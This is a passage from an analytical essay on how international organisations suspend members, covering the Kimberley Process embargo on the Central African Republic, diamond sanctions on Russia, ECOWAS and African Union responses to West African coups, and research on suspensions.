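The ban stopped exports but not mining. Dealers in the capital could still buy and store stones, and smugglers could take them across the border. *Blood diamonds still at Central African mining sector's heart* reports that UN experts estimated 140,000 carats, worth $24 million, left the country illegally in 2014. Much of this went through Cameroon, where one diamond buyer quoted in *From Conflict to Illicit* called tracing stones between the two countries "a joke".

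As fighting eased in the west of the Central African Republic, the Kimberley Process (KP) agreed in 2015 to allow diamond exports from areas where the government was in control, rebels were absent, people could move safely and officials could trace the stones. Berberati, in the south-west, was the first area to export again, in 2016, and by 2019 eight districts could do so. At first the KP had to authorise each shipment. Traders complained of delays, so from 2019 the country only had to notify the KP, which checked shipments afterwards.

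The eight districts had once produced 65 to 75 per cent of the country's diamonds, so a recovery in legal trade there should have returned exports to around two thirds of their old level. Exports never passed 15 per cent of the old level between 2016 and 2019, and they stayed below 25 per cent after the KP relaxed its checks, according to *Failed embargo, new crises* (2025), Rough & Polished's digest of fieldwork by the International Peace Information Service (IPIS), a research institute in Antwerp. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC) put legal exports at almost $14 million in 2022, up from $11.6 million in 2021.

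No more districts reopened after 2019. By then the government had brought in the Wagner Group, a Russian private military company, to fight the rebels. Wagner also obtained mining permits, drove out miners by force and traded diamonds and gold, according to IPIS. Western participants distrusted Russia's role, and American and European projects to improve the country's mining controls stalled. The KP had announced a review mission in 2019 but kept postponing it for security reasons. Lifting a suspension takes a consensus, just as imposing one does, so a few doubtful participants were able to keep most mining areas closed for another five years.

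The United Arab Emirates took the chair in 2024. Its representative, Ahmed bin Sulayem, visited the Central African Republic in February and pressed for the mission, which took place in September. On 15 November the plenary in Dubai lifted the ban completely, on the sole condition that the country report on its progress in 2025. Most delegates stood and cheered, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic*.

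### What the ban did

IPIS's *Diamonds, conflict and crime in the Central African Republic* provides the most detailed evidence on the ban's effects. It draws on interviews with miners, traders, officials and foreign experts.

Smuggling was common before 2013. In 2008 the World Bank estimated that smugglers took 25 to 40 per cent of the country's diamonds. During the ban the share rose to as much as 95 per cent, according to IPIS. The larger volumes attracted better-organised criminals, including a trader on whom the UN had once imposed a travel ban in connection with conflict diamonds from Liberia. Some legal dealers seem to have exported a few stones to keep their paperwork in order while selling many more without recording the sales.

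The ban did not cut off the rebels' income either. At first armed groups took over more mines to make up for lower prices, and mining increased in the eastern town of Sam Ouandja. Later they earned more from gold, which was not banned. Rebel income from diamonds eventually fell. IPIS attributes this mainly to the shift to gold, which the ban sped up, and to a 2021 offensive by the army, Wagner and Rwandan troops.

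The miners probably suffered most. Almost all of the country's diamonds come from people digging by hand, and in 2009 IPIS estimated that this work supported 13 per cent of the population. Traders paid them less because the stones were illegal and might be hard to resell. Many miners switched from diamonds to gold. The partial reopening helped in some places, such as Boda, where Muslim and Christian miners went back to working together.

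These findings do not fully separate the effects of the ban from those of the war. Many of the traders who used to lend miners money were Muslims who fled to Cameroon, and sectarian killings would have driven them out with or without a ban. World prices for rough diamonds also fell in 2015. IPIS belongs to the civil society coalition and has long argued for reform of the KP, so it is not a neutral observer. But Beevor (2024), in *A blunt tool for a delicate task*, also found that legal exports shrank, the illicit share of the market grew and more people turned to gold.

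The ban had another weakness, which better border controls would not have fixed. It was supposed to deprive rebels of money, but the KP imposed it on the whole country. The government had to defeat the rebels before the ban could be lifted, and losing its diamond taxes made that harder. In the terms of the earlier model, the government lacked the means to comply, at least until Wagner arrived.

### Why the KP lifted it

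The official reason was that conditions had improved. The review mission found that the country met the KP's minimum requirements. Feriel Zerouki, then president of the World Diamond Council, which represents the industry, argued that the ban was no longer helping anyone there.

IPIS's *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic* gives a more political account. Russia first put the matter on the agenda while it held the chair in 2020 and 2021, and the UAE then pushed much harder. African participants objected to the ban as an infringement of sovereignty. Participants in the Dubai debate paid little attention to UN and NGO reports of continuing violence around the mines. The UAE also had a commercial interest, because most of the Central African Republic's legal diamonds go to Dubai, and bin Sulayem runs the free-trade zone that hosts Dubai's diamond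 exchange.

Both accounts can be true. The coalition, including IPIS, supported lifting the ban because it was hurting miners without achieving its purpose. IPIS objects that the participants presented the decision as a success and made no plan for what would follow. The same week, the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, a body that sets standards for openness in mining and oil, suspended the country.

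Events since then support the sceptics. A miner's 177-carat diamond, one of the largest in the country's history, disappeared in January 2025. Sources told GI-TOC that a licensed South African trader had agreed to pay $5 million for it, but that the deal collapsed after Wagner's local leader intervened. *Malicious markets* (Dukhan and De Koning, 2026) places Wagner and the presidency at the centre of the country's criminal markets.

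IPIS predicts that this will be the Kimberley Process's last embargo. If participants cannot recognise conflict diamonds in a country where armed groups still fight over the mines, they are unlikely to recognise them anywhere else.

### Russia and the G7's import ban

Russia mines about a third of the world's diamonds. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the KP could not treat Russian stones as conflict diamonds, because its definition covers only diamonds that fund rebel movements. Changing the definition requires consensus, so Russia, as a participant, can block it. Russia and its allies have also kept the subject off the agenda. The EU's diplomatic service complained in *Kimberley Process* (EEAS, 2025) that the KP "was prevented from discussing" how Russian diamonds pay for the war.

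The G7 governments therefore used their own laws. The United States stopped direct imports of Russian diamonds in March 2022, but this left a large gap because a Russian stone cut in India still counted as Indian. In December 2023 the G7 leaders agreed on a wider ban, which ended direct imports in January 2024. From March the United States and the EU also refused Russian stones of one carat or more cut in other countries, and in September they lowered the limit to half a carat.

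Russia could not veto any of this, and the ban covers polished stones, which the KP never did. The United States alone buys about half of the world's diamond jewellery, so the G7 has valuable market access to withhold. The ban's weak point is proof of origin. Traders can combine rough stones from several countries and obtain a KP certificate for "mixed origin", which does not show whether any of them are Russian. The EU planned to make a tracing system compulsory but postponed it more than once. India, which cuts more than 90 per cent of the world's diamonds, has not joined the ban.

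The ban's effect on Russia is hard to measure. Revenue at Alrosa, Russia's main diamond company, fell by about a quarter in 2024. But revenue at De Beers, which faced no sanctions, fell by nearly as much, because demand for mined diamonds was weak everywhere.

### Attempts to change the definition

IMPACT's *False Consumer Confidence in Diamonds* (2017) describes how the consensus rule blocked a 2012 attempt by the coalition and some governments to widen the definition. A later effort, which lasted three years, failed in 2019. In May 2025 the African producing countries proposed their own text, which would have covered violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks and private military companies, but not by state forces.

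At the Dubai plenary that November, about 30 countries, including every African participant present, supported the African text. The EU, Canada, Britain, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine rejected it because it left out state actors, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”* (2025). African governments replied that including state actors would violate their sovereignty. Hans Merket, a researcher at IPIS, thought the effort had been hopeless from the start because the EU would never accept a new definition in a scheme that certifies Russian diamonds as conflict-free.

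The Western governments blocked a text that might have covered Wagner because it would not have covered the Russian army. Their position is consistent, but it left them with the old definition, which covers neither. Bin Sulayem blamed "a very small minority" for the failure. The coalition's coordinator, Jaff Bamenjo, disagreed, saying "vetoes came from all sides", according to Rapaport's *Kimberley Process Fails to Expand Conflict-Diamond Definition*.

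A majority vote would probably not have given the EU what it wanted either. Only about half the participants had declared support for the African text, and almost certainly fewer would have supported a version aimed at state forces. The consensus rule protects Russia, as do the many governments that do not want outsiders to judge their own armies.

KP members now find it hard to agree even on routine business. Israel blocked Qatar's bid for the 2026 chair, and South Africa objected to the UAE staying on for another year. The 2025 plenary ended without a chair for 2026. India eventually took the post, although several African producers had wanted an African producer to hold it, according to Diamond World's *African producing nations raise concerns about India taking over as KP chair*.

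The 2026 plenary in New Delhi ended on 4 December, again without a new definition of conflict diamonds. Participants could not even agree on whether to acknowledge concerns about Russia's diamonds, the coalition said in IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*. They adopted four decisions, all administrative, including the permanent secretariat's budget and the choice of Armenia as chair for 2028, according to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026). Ghana takes over as chair in 2027, and the industry will ask it to try again to reach agreement on a definition.

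### Small producers and large ones

These cases suggest that the threat of losing trade access disciplines small producers but not large ones. The KP removed the Republic of Congo and suspended the Central African Republic, but it only imposed monitoring on Zimbabwe and did nothing about Russia. The obvious reason is that participants could do without 0.3 per cent of the world's diamonds, whereas excluding Russia would deprive India's cutters of a large part of their supply.

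Venezuela does not fit this pattern, because it was a very small producer and still kept its membership. The Central African Republic does not fit either, if discipline means that a government changes its conduct to regain its trade. Its government could not do what the KP asked, and diamonds are so easy to hide that sellers could readily turn to smugglers instead of the legal market. Smuggling also weakens controls on advanced AI chips. Of the countries that lost access to legal trade, only the Republic of Congo clearly reformed to recover it. Lebanon also lost access, but it had merely failed to pass a law.

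The claim also conflates a country's share of the world diamond market with its dependence on diamonds. Market share determines how much other countries lose by excluding it, but its own loss depends on how much of its income comes from diamonds. Diamonds make up about 1 per cent of Russia's exports, so even a full KP suspension would have been a weak penalty against a government at war. Botswana produced 26 per cent of the world's diamonds by value in 2013, more than Russia, and diamonds usually bring in around four fifths of its export earnings. Excluding Botswana would cost other countries as much as excluding Russia, but Botswana would have far more reason to give way.

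## Coup suspensions in Africa and the Sahel states' exit from ECOWAS

The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) had a great deal to withhold from Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, whereas the Kimberley Process had little to withhold from most countries. All three states are landlocked, so most of their imports arrive through other countries' ports, and they share a central bank with five coastal neighbours. Soldiers seized power in each state between 2020 and 2023. ECOWAS, then a bloc of 15 countries with free trade and visa-free travel, suspended all three and cut Mali and Niger off from much of the regional economy. None returned to elected rule, and all three left the bloc in January 2025.

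### The rules on coups

Soldiers have overthrown African governments about 100 times since 1952, according to *Spotlight* (2025) from ISS, a South African research institute. For most of that period, other African governments treated a coup as an internal matter. They changed the rules in July 2000 at a summit in Lomé, Togo. In the Lomé Declaration, the OAU (2000), which the African Union (AU) later replaced, promised to immediately condemn every coup and suspend the new government from its main decision-making bodies. If the government did not restore constitutional order within six months, it would face targeted sanctions, such as visa bans and trade restrictions, which were not supposed to hurt ordinary citizens disproportionately.

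The same summit adopted the AU's founding treaty, the Constitutive Act, and Article 30 of that treaty bars governments that come to power by unconstitutional means from the AU's activities (African Union, 2000). The African Union's *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance* (2007) gives the decision to the Peace and Security Council, a body of 15 elected member states. Once the council finds that a coup has taken place and that diplomacy has failed, it must suspend the country immediately. The charter also goes further than Lomé by treating changes to the constitution made to prevent a democratic change of government as a breach, and by forbidding coup leaders to stand in the elections that restore democracy.

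ECOWAS's heads of state decide which penalties to impose on a member. Article 45 of the bloc's 2001 protocol on democracy, as reproduced by the African Court, allows only three: refusing to support the country's candidates for international posts, refusing to hold meetings there, and suspending it from decision-making. ECOWAS's *Supplementary Act A/SP.13/02/12 on Sanctions Against Member States* (2012) extended the list to 15, including an arms embargo and "legitimate force". The list does not mention closing borders or banning trade, but it is open-ended. The Act also requires ECOWAS to apply sanctions in increasing order of severity and rules out any appeal to a court.

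A junta has no seat from which to block these measures, so both organisations can act within days and avoid the deadlock that stalled Article 7 and the Kimberley Process.

### Suspension, sanctions and force

ECOWAS used three different tools in response to coups, though news reports often call them all "sanctions". Suspension keeps a government out of meetings, economic sanctions cut off its trade and money, and the threat of force is aimed at the junta itself. ECOWAS combined them differently in each country.

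| | Suspension | Economic sanctions | Threat of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | August to October 2020, then from May 2021 | August to October 2020, then January to July 2022 | Standby force on alert from January 2022 |
| Burkina Faso | From January 2022 | Lighter measures, with no border closure | None |
| Niger | By the AU from August 2023, by ECOWAS from December 2023 | July 2023 to February 2024 | One-week ultimatum, then an order to deploy troops |

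Niger shows that ECOWAS can impose sanctions on a member without suspending it. ECOWAS imposed its harshest economic sanctions four days after the coup but waited more than four months to suspend the country, because it still recognised the detained president, Mohamed Bazoum. His foreign minister represented Niger at the summit that ordered troops to restore him to office.

### Mali and Burkina Faso, 2020 to 2022

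Mali's army overthrew President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta on 18 August 2020. ECOWAS closed its borders with Mali the same day, and the AU suspended the country the next day. Both lifted these measures in October, after the junta had appointed a civilian president and promised elections within 18 months. In May 2021 Colonel Assimi Goïta, who had led the first coup, removed the civilian president. ECOWAS suspended Mali within a week, and the AU followed two days later, according to Africanews' *Coups why the AU acted tough on Mali but ignored Chad* (2021).

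These suspensions did not keep Mali's junta to its timetable. Elections were due in February 2022, but at the end of 2021 the junta proposed holding the presidential vote in December 2026. After a visit from the ECOWAS mediator, it proposed December 2025 instead. ECOWAS leaders called this "totally unacceptable" in their *Final Communique* (2022). On 9 January 2022 they closed their borders with Mali, stopped most trade and froze the state's assets at the regional central bank. They exempted food, medicine, fuel and electricity. The West African Economic and Monetary Union (WAEMU), the eight countries that share the CFA franc, also shut Mali out of the regional financial markets, according to Leiden University's *ECOWAS imposes heavy sanctions on Mali following refusal to hold elections* (2022).

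The asset freeze did more damage than the closed borders. Mali could still import through Mauritania, which is not in ECOWAS, and through Guinea, whose own junta kept the border open. But it could not use its frozen money to pay its debts, and it defaulted on more than $300 million, according to DW's *ECOWAS* (2022). Many of the unpaid creditors were banks elsewhere in the currency union, so the neighbours shared the cost. In March 2022 WAEMU's court ordered the union to suspend its sanctions, but they continued until July.

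By then the junta had agreed to hand over power by March 2024, 21 months earlier than its second offer. On 3 July ECOWAS lifted the economic sanctions but kept the suspension. In January it had said it would lift the sanctions gradually as Mali made verified progress towards elections, rather like the IMF lending in tranches. Instead it gave up all its economic leverage in return for a timetable and a new electoral law. Mali postponed the presidential election in September 2023, and in July 2025 its unelected legislature gave Goïta a five-year renewable term. Mali had still not held the election by the end of December 2025, the date ECOWAS had found unacceptable.

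ECOWAS treated Burkina Faso more leniently. The army removed President Roch Kaboré on 24 January 2022, and ECOWAS leaders met by video four days later, according to another *Final Communique* (2022). They suspended the country but did not close its borders. In July they accepted a promise to restore constitutional rule within 24 months. ICTJ's *ECOWAS Leaders Lift Mali Sanctions, Agree on Burkina Transition* (2022) contrasts these "lesser punishments" with the treatment of Mali. A second coup that September brought Captain Ibrahim Traoré to power. He at first kept to the deadline, but in 2024 his government extended the transition by five years.

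### Niger, 2023 to 2024

The coup in Niger on 26 July 2023 was the region's sixth in three years, and ECOWAS, chaired by Nigeria's new president, Bola Tinubu, decided to punish it harshly to deter others. On 30 July the leaders closed their borders with Niger, closed the airspace to commercial flights, stopped all trade and financial transactions, and froze the state's accounts, according to ECOWAS's *Final Communique* (2023). This time they made no exception for food or medicine. Nigeria, which supplied most of Niger's electricity, cut it off. The leaders also gave the junta a week to reinstate President Bazoum and said they might use force if it did not.

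The threat had some credibility because ECOWAS troops had entered the Gambia in January 2017, after Yahya Jammeh lost an election and refused to step down, and he left within days. But Jammeh had few soldiers and no allies. In Niger the week passed, and on 10 August the leaders ordered their standby force to deploy, as a second *Final Communique* (2023) records. The force never deployed. Nigeria's senate opposed a war, and Mali and Burkina Faso had announced they would treat an attack on Niger as an attack on themselves. The AU suspended Niger on 22 August, almost four weeks after the coup, without endorsing an intervention.

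The economic sanctions lasted nearly seven months. World Bank's *Economic Update 2024 Niger* (2024) gives the fullest account of what happened to the economy.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Economic growth in 2023 | 2.0%, against a forecast of 6.9% |
| Recorded exports in 2023 | Down 8.1% |
| Recorded imports in 2023 | Down 12% |
| Average inflation in 2023 | 1.2% in the first half, 6.3% in the second |
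| Overdue payments to bondholders, February 2024 | $512 million, or 3.1% of annual output |

The ECOWAS sanctions clearly caused some of this damage, but not all of it. In a survey by Niger's chamber of commerce, firms reported 42,000 tonnes of goods stuck in transit, mostly in Benin and Nigeria, and at least half of the firms were paying over 20 per cent more for energy. But foreign donors also withheld money worth about 7.5 per cent of Niger's annual output, which they might have done after the coup anyway. The World Bank does not estimate the two effects separately.

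Niger's government coped better than ECOWAS had probably expected. It sent lorries through Burkina Faso under military escort, generated more of its own electricity and collected taxes in cash, which bypassed its frozen accounts. Niger also has an oil refinery and a long border with Nigeria, across which smuggling is common. The following year growth recovered to 8.4 per cent, mainly because of oil exports and a good harvest, according to the World Bank's *Niger economy rebounds in 2024 thanks to large scale oil exports* (2025). The debt problems lasted longer, and the World Bank and the IMF raised their rating of Niger's risk of debt distress from moderate to high.

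Households were less able to adapt. The number of people short of food in late 2023 was 13 per cent higher than a year earlier. FIDH's *Niger* (2023) reported that human rights groups had warned within days of the coup that civilians were its main victims and that the sanctions would add to their hardship. Qatar Tribune's *Inflation forces Nigeriens to adapt what they eat* reported that shoppers in the capital still found imported food expensive almost a year after the sanctions ended. By then the government was partly responsible, because it had refused to reopen the border with Benin, Niger's main route to the sea.

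Mali's junta made a concession under pressure and Niger's made none, although Niger faced heavier sanctions. The most likely reason is that ECOWAS asked less of Mali. It wanted an earlier election date from Mali's junta, but it told Niger's generals to give up power within a week, after which they could expect to stand trial. In the earlier model's terms, *c* was close to everything the generals had, while most of the harm from the sanctions fell on other people.

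### Withdrawal

In September 2023 the three juntas signed a defence pact, the Alliance of Sahel States (AES), under which an attack on one is an attack on all. On 28 January 2024 they announced that they were leaving ECOWAS immediately. They accused it of coming under foreign influence and becoming a threat to its members, according to The Guardian (Nigeria). They also complained about the sanctions and the lack of help against the jihadist groups that control much of their countryside.

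ECOWAS met four weeks later and lifted almost all the sanctions on Niger, although Bazoum was still a prisoner and the junta had produced no plan for elections. ECOWAS's *Final Communique* (2024) cites Lent, the approach of Ramadan and an appeal from Yakubu Gowon, one of the bloc's founders. DW's *How will Niger benefit from lifted ECOWAS sanctions?* suggests that the withdrawal announcement was the real reason, which is much more plausible, since the communiqué spends several pages on the harm a departure would cause. The three countries had 17 per cent of ECOWAS's 425 million people, and the bloc's development bank had more than a fifth of its portfolio there. Russia had used the same tactic on the Council of Europe in 2019, regaining its voting rights partly by threatening to leave.

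The juntas left ECOWAS despite the concession. In July 2024 they turned the alliance into a confederation. ECOWAS's treaty requires a year's notice, so their membership ended on 29 January 2025. They had refused ECOWAS's offer of six more months to change their minds.

The three states did not leave WAEMU, although it had frozen the accounts of two of them. It is a separate organisation with its own treaty, and leaving it would have been far more expensive because they would have had to create a currency and a central bank, build up foreign reserves and find new buyers for their government debt while fighting an insurgency. WAEMU also guarantees free trade and movement among its members, which include Benin, Togo, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal. These four countries have most of the ports that the Sahel uses, and Côte d'Ivoire is home to millions of people of Burkinabe and Malian origin. Staying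 in WAEMU therefore replaced much of what the three gave up in ECOWAS, but not preferential access to Nigeria and Ghana, the two largest ECOWAS economies outside the currency union.

### Trade and travel since January 2025

On the day the three states left, ECOWAS told its members to keep recognising, until further notice, the ECOWAS passports and identity cards of those states' citizens, to let them travel without visas and to treat their goods as before. The AES had already promised visa-free entry to ECOWAS citizens. In March 2025 it introduced a 0.5 per cent levy on imports from outside the confederation. Trade is therefore no longer entirely free, but the feared break has not happened.

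Progress toward a permanent settlement has been slow. AES experts were still drafting a negotiating framework in June 2026, according to allAfrica's *Afrique de l'Ouest* (2026). Ministers from the two sides held their first meeting under the new dialogue in Dakar on 17 October. Olugbode's *West Africa* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up working groups but did not fix a date for the next session. The aim is a "balanced, realistic" framework agreement, according to Agence Afrique's *La CEDEAO et l’AES s’apprêtent à conclure un accord-cadre de coopération* (2026).

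The agenda has changed in the juntas' favour. aBamako's *AES-CEDEAO : la libre circulation, la sécurité et le développement* (2026) lists the main topics in Dakar as security, free movement, development and humanitarian aid, with respect for each state's sovereignty as a principle. It does not mention elections. When the three states were members, they had to discuss a return to civilian rule before they could get normal trade, but they can now discuss trade separately.

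### Chad, Gabon and Guinea

The juntas also had a fair complaint that suspensions were applied inconsistently. In April 2021 President Idriss Déby of Chad died of wounds received while visiting troops at the front. A military council led by his son Mahamat took over, although the constitution gave the interim presidency to the speaker of parliament. ISS's *The AU reneges on its stance against coups d'état* points out that the Peace and Security Council effectively recognised the takeover as unconstitutional but did not suspend Chad. The council suspended Mali less than three weeks later.

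Chad's defenders argued that its army was indispensable against jihadists and that nobody had overthrown an elected president. Handy (2021), in *AU balancing act on Chad’s coup sets a disturbing precedent*, called the decision a trade-off "based on questionable assumptions" that left Chadians with little guarantee of a constitutional transition. This assessment proved right, as the council had asked junta members not to stand for election, but Mahamat Déby stood in May 2024 and won. Amani Africa's *A moment of reckoning for the AU in Chad* had warned that the AU's reaction to his candidacy would set a precedent for six countries then under suspension.

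Two of the six have since followed his example. General Brice Oligui Nguema, who seized power in Gabon in August 2023, won an election in April 2025 with about 95 per cent of the vote, and the AU readmitted the country that month. Mamadi Doumbouya, who overthrew Guinea's president in 2021 and promised not to run, won with about 87 per cent in December 2025. The AU and ECOWAS readmitted Guinea in early 2026. The democracy charter's ban on coup leaders is supposed to prevent such results, but in practice a junta can regain its seat by holding an election that its leader is sure to win.

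Elected presidents who bend the rules have been even less likely to face punishment. Alassane Ouattara in Côte d'Ivoire and Alpha Condé in Guinea both won disputed third terms in 2020 after new constitutions reset their term limits, and neither organisation punished them. In July 2022 the governments of Togo, Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire blocked proposals to tighten ECOWAS's rules, according to campaigners in Blueprint's *Sanction regime against violations of term elongation*. This made it easier for the juntas to describe ECOWAS as a club of presidents protecting one another.

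### The coups of 2025

Soldiers took power in Madagascar on 14 October 2025 and in Guinea-Bissau on 26 November, the day before the electoral commission was due to announce the result of a presidential election. The AU suspended each country within two days of its coup, and ECOWAS also suspended Guinea-Bissau. ECOWAS leaders demanded a short transition and threatened targeted sanctions against anyone who obstructed it, but they did not impose an embargo as they had on Niger. In January 2026, Guinea-Bissau's junta set elections for 6 December.

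Fast suspension has evidently not deterred coups. Nine presidents attended the summit that imposed the embargo on Mali in January 2022. Of these, Kaboré lost power 15 days later, Bazoum in 2023 and Umaro Sissoco Embaló of Guinea-Bissau in 2025. Some observers suspect that Embaló staged his own overthrow to avoid losing the election.

A fourth, Patrice Talon of Benin, nearly joined them on 7 December 2025, when mutinous soldiers announced on television that they had removed him. His government asked for help, Nigerian aircraft attacked the mutineers the same day, and ECOWAS sent troops. The coup failed. Force was realistic in Benin because the president was free to request it and most of the army still backed him. In Niger, the presidential guard held the president, and the rest of the army joined the coup within a day.

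### Why the three left

DW's *Niger* (2024) reports the juntas' own explanation that they left because of the sanctions. Two other suspensions offer some support for this. Guinea was suspended from ECOWAS for more than four years but faced only mild economic measures, and it did not leave. The three Sahel states have also remained in the AU, which suspended them without restricting their trade.

Hellquist and Palestini's *Regional sanctions and the struggle for democracy* (2020) gives two reasons to expect sanctions among neighbours to cause less conflict. Members of a regional organisation have to go on living side by side, so they should avoid long disputes, and a member will find it harder to discredit penalties it agreed to in advance. The first reason fits the talks in Dakar quite well, but the second fails here, perhaps because the border closures and trade bans did not appear in the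 texts the members had signed.

But the timing does not fit the juntas' explanation well. By January 2024 the economic sanctions on Mali had been over for 18 months, and Burkina Faso had never faced an embargo. ECOWAS lifted most of the sanctions on Niger eleven months before the withdrawal took effect, but the three states still left. If frozen accounts had been their main grievance, they should have left WAEMU too.

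The other reading is that the juntas had found outside backers and would have left anyway. Mali is the best evidence for this. Mercenaries from Russia's Wagner Group were arriving by December 2021, and ECOWAS expressed concern about "private security agents" in the communiqué that announced the embargo. Goïta's government had therefore begun to replace its Western partners before the heaviest sanctions started. The Los Angeles Times article *African Union suspends Niger until 'the effective restoration of constitutional order'* (August 2023) reported that some of the region's juntas were looking to Russia.

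In Niger, by contrast, Russian military instructors arrived only in April 2024, after the junta had announced its withdrawal from ECOWAS, and American troops stayed until that summer. Russia could protect a junta from its enemies, but it could not replace the nearby ports and markets that ECOWAS provided. China was more useful financially, since its state oil company advanced Niger $400 million in April 2024, but that also came after the decision to leave.

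Both readings give too little weight to the threat of force. ECOWAS was the only one of the three organisations to threaten force, and the only one the juntas left. The ultimatum to Niger gave them a reason to form a defence pact and let them present their departure as self-defence. Remaining in a bloc that had ordered an invasion of one of them would also have been awkward. Suspension had already taken away their say in ECOWAS, so they had less to lose by leaving. Unlike Greece, which left the Council of Europe in 1969 to avoid expulsion, the Sahel states were not facing expulsion.

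Pressure from ECOWAS probably mattered more in Niger's decision to leave than in Mali's. Mali was already moving towards Russia and had no intention of holding the elections that ECOWAS kept asking for, so it might well have left even without the 2023 confrontation over Niger. Niger's junta was only days old when ECOWAS threatened it and had not yet chosen its allies, so the sanctions and the ultimatum probably led it to leave. No Sahel junta has been punished as severely as Niger's while lacking both allies next door and the prospect of Russian help, so there is no comparison that would support a firmer conclusion.

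## What the record of all suspensions shows

Well-known suspensions may be unusual, so it helps to look at the rest. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 488 exits between 1914 and 2022, involving 198 states and 534 organisations. Of these, 387 were voluntary withdrawals, which leaves about 101 suspensions, or roughly one a year.

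### Counting suspensions

No central register records when states leave organisations, so von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched news databases and filled the gaps from the organisations' archives and other secondary sources. They included only treaty-based organisations with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. This leaves out the G8 and the Kimberley Process, as well as frozen EU funds and delayed IMF tranches.

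The total is approximate. *The Punishment Phase* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2014), a conference paper written eight years before the data end, had already reported 95 suspensions since the Second World War. The AU and ECOWAS together imposed eight more on Mali, Guinea and Burkina Faso from 2020 to 2022, so the two counts must use different inclusion rules. News searches probably also miss some quiet cases, such as a small organisation that takes away a member's vote over unpaid dues.

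Political backsliding was the most common ground for suspension, accounting for 53 of the 95 cases in the 2014 paper. The paper defines it broadly, to include coups, rigged elections, human rights violations, racial discrimination and states of emergency. The other suspensions followed unpaid dues, military intervention abroad or other broken obligations. The paper suggests that backsliding leads the list partly because a government can reverse it alone, whereas an economic or security dispute usually needs negotiation with other states. A coup also happens on a particular day, which gives the other members an obvious moment to respond. Orbán's government dismantled Hungary's institutions one law at a time, so the EU never had such a moment.

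Most African suspensions followed coups. Hardt and Sasley (2018), in *Membership Suspension across Five Regional Organizations (1991–2014)*, list AU suspensions of Mauritania in 2005 and 2008, Guinea in 2008, Madagascar in 2009 and Niger in 2010, all after soldiers or their allies took power. Over the same period, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which decides by consensus, suspended nobody.

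The 2014 paper examined 229 founding charters and found a suspension clause in 77 of them, about a third. Only 18 of those 77 also contained a commitment to democracy, human rights or the rule of law, and only five of those 18 organisations had ever suspended a member for political backsliding.

But organisations with no suspension clause have suspended members too. The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, passed a special resolution to suspend South Africa although it had no power to suspend anyone. Some of the measures against Russia in 2022 had no explicit basis in the organisations' rules either, as Buscemi shows. General treaty law also allows the other parties to a treaty to suspend it by unanimous agreement after a serious breach, so a missing clause is a weak excuse for inaction.

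### Who gets suspended

Most governments that backslide keep their seats. Regional organisations vary greatly in whether they respond at all, even in democratic regions, according to Daniela Donno's *Who Is Punished?* (2010). In *Credible Commitments?* (2019), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tried to explain this variation using worldwide data on suspensions and charter commitments from 1980 to 2010. They asked which backsliding members were suspended by organisations that had made democratic commitments.

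The first part of their answer is that members protect geopolitically important states, above all those with large oil reserves. The second is that demanding voting rules and a large membership give more governments a chance to block a suspension. The paper concludes that a state can often remain a member after violating its democratic commitments. In the earlier model's terms, *q* depends on who breaks the rules and how the club votes, as well as on how serious the breach is.

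The AU has suspended every country that had a coup since 2003 except Chad, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Why aren’t sanctions preventing coups in Africa?* This record fits the finding on size even though the AU has 55 members, because a council of 15 decides on suspensions, which avoids most of the difficulty that a large membership creates.

Oil does not always protect a government from suspension either. The Commonwealth suspended Nigeria, one of Africa's largest oil producers, in 1995 after its military rulers executed the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and other activists. In 2011 the Arab League suspended Libya, which has the continent's largest oil reserves, over its violence against protesters. This decision was a surprise because most of the League's governments were autocracies that might one day have faced similar protests. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recall in Duck of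 Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026) that this surprise and the suspension of Syria led them to start their research.

The 2014 paper, which used data up to 2007, emphasised other factors. It found that organisations were more likely to suspend weaker states, repeat offenders and governments responsible for the worst breaches. American allies seemed to escape more often, but that result was not statistically significant. Randall Stone did find favouritism towards American allies in IMF lending. The difference makes sense because the United States is the IMF's largest shareholder but does not belong to the AU or the Commonwealth, which imposed many of the suspensions.

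### What exit costs a state

After either kind of exit, political risk firms are more likely to downgrade the country, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. Other states become less likely to sign treaties with it, and it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. Investors and other governments see membership as a sign that a state keeps its commitments, so when a state loses it, they become more cautious about unrelated dealings.

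Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's most detailed results concern states that left voluntarily. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (2025) examines economic organisations and finds that investor confidence falls after a withdrawal, but that the material damage is limited on average. It gives three reasons for this. Governments tend to leave when they have little to lose by leaving, they can often find substitutes, and some gain from being free of the rules.

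A suspended government has less choice about when it loses its seat, so suspension could harm it more than these averages imply. Its losses are also harder to measure, because a coup would frighten investors even if no organisation reacted. To isolate the effect of suspension, researchers would need to compare suspended countries with countries that had similar coups in similar years but kept their seats. Given the AU's record, very few African countries would be in the second group.

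Higher borrowing costs may punish a government without changing its conduct. Readmission is a poor measure of whether conduct changed. The Commonwealth readmitted Nigeria in 1999 after a return to civilian rule, but the dictator Sani Abacha had died suddenly the year before, and his successor called the elections. Pakistan was suspended after Pervez Musharraf's coup in 1999 and readmitted in 2004 with Musharraf still president. The Commonwealth suspended it again in 2007, when he declared a state of emergency. A data set that counted Pakistan's return in 2004 as a success would be counting a change that lasted three years and left the coup leader in office.

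The same doubt applies to repeat offenders. The 2014 paper suggests that organisations suspend them more readily because the penalty worked before, but a second offence is also evidence that the first penalty had no lasting effect.

### Threats that work leave no record

Even a perfect measure of conduct after suspension would miss the governments that behaved well because they feared suspension. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas acknowledged this in 2014, noting that if the threat deters misconduct, suspensions should be rare.

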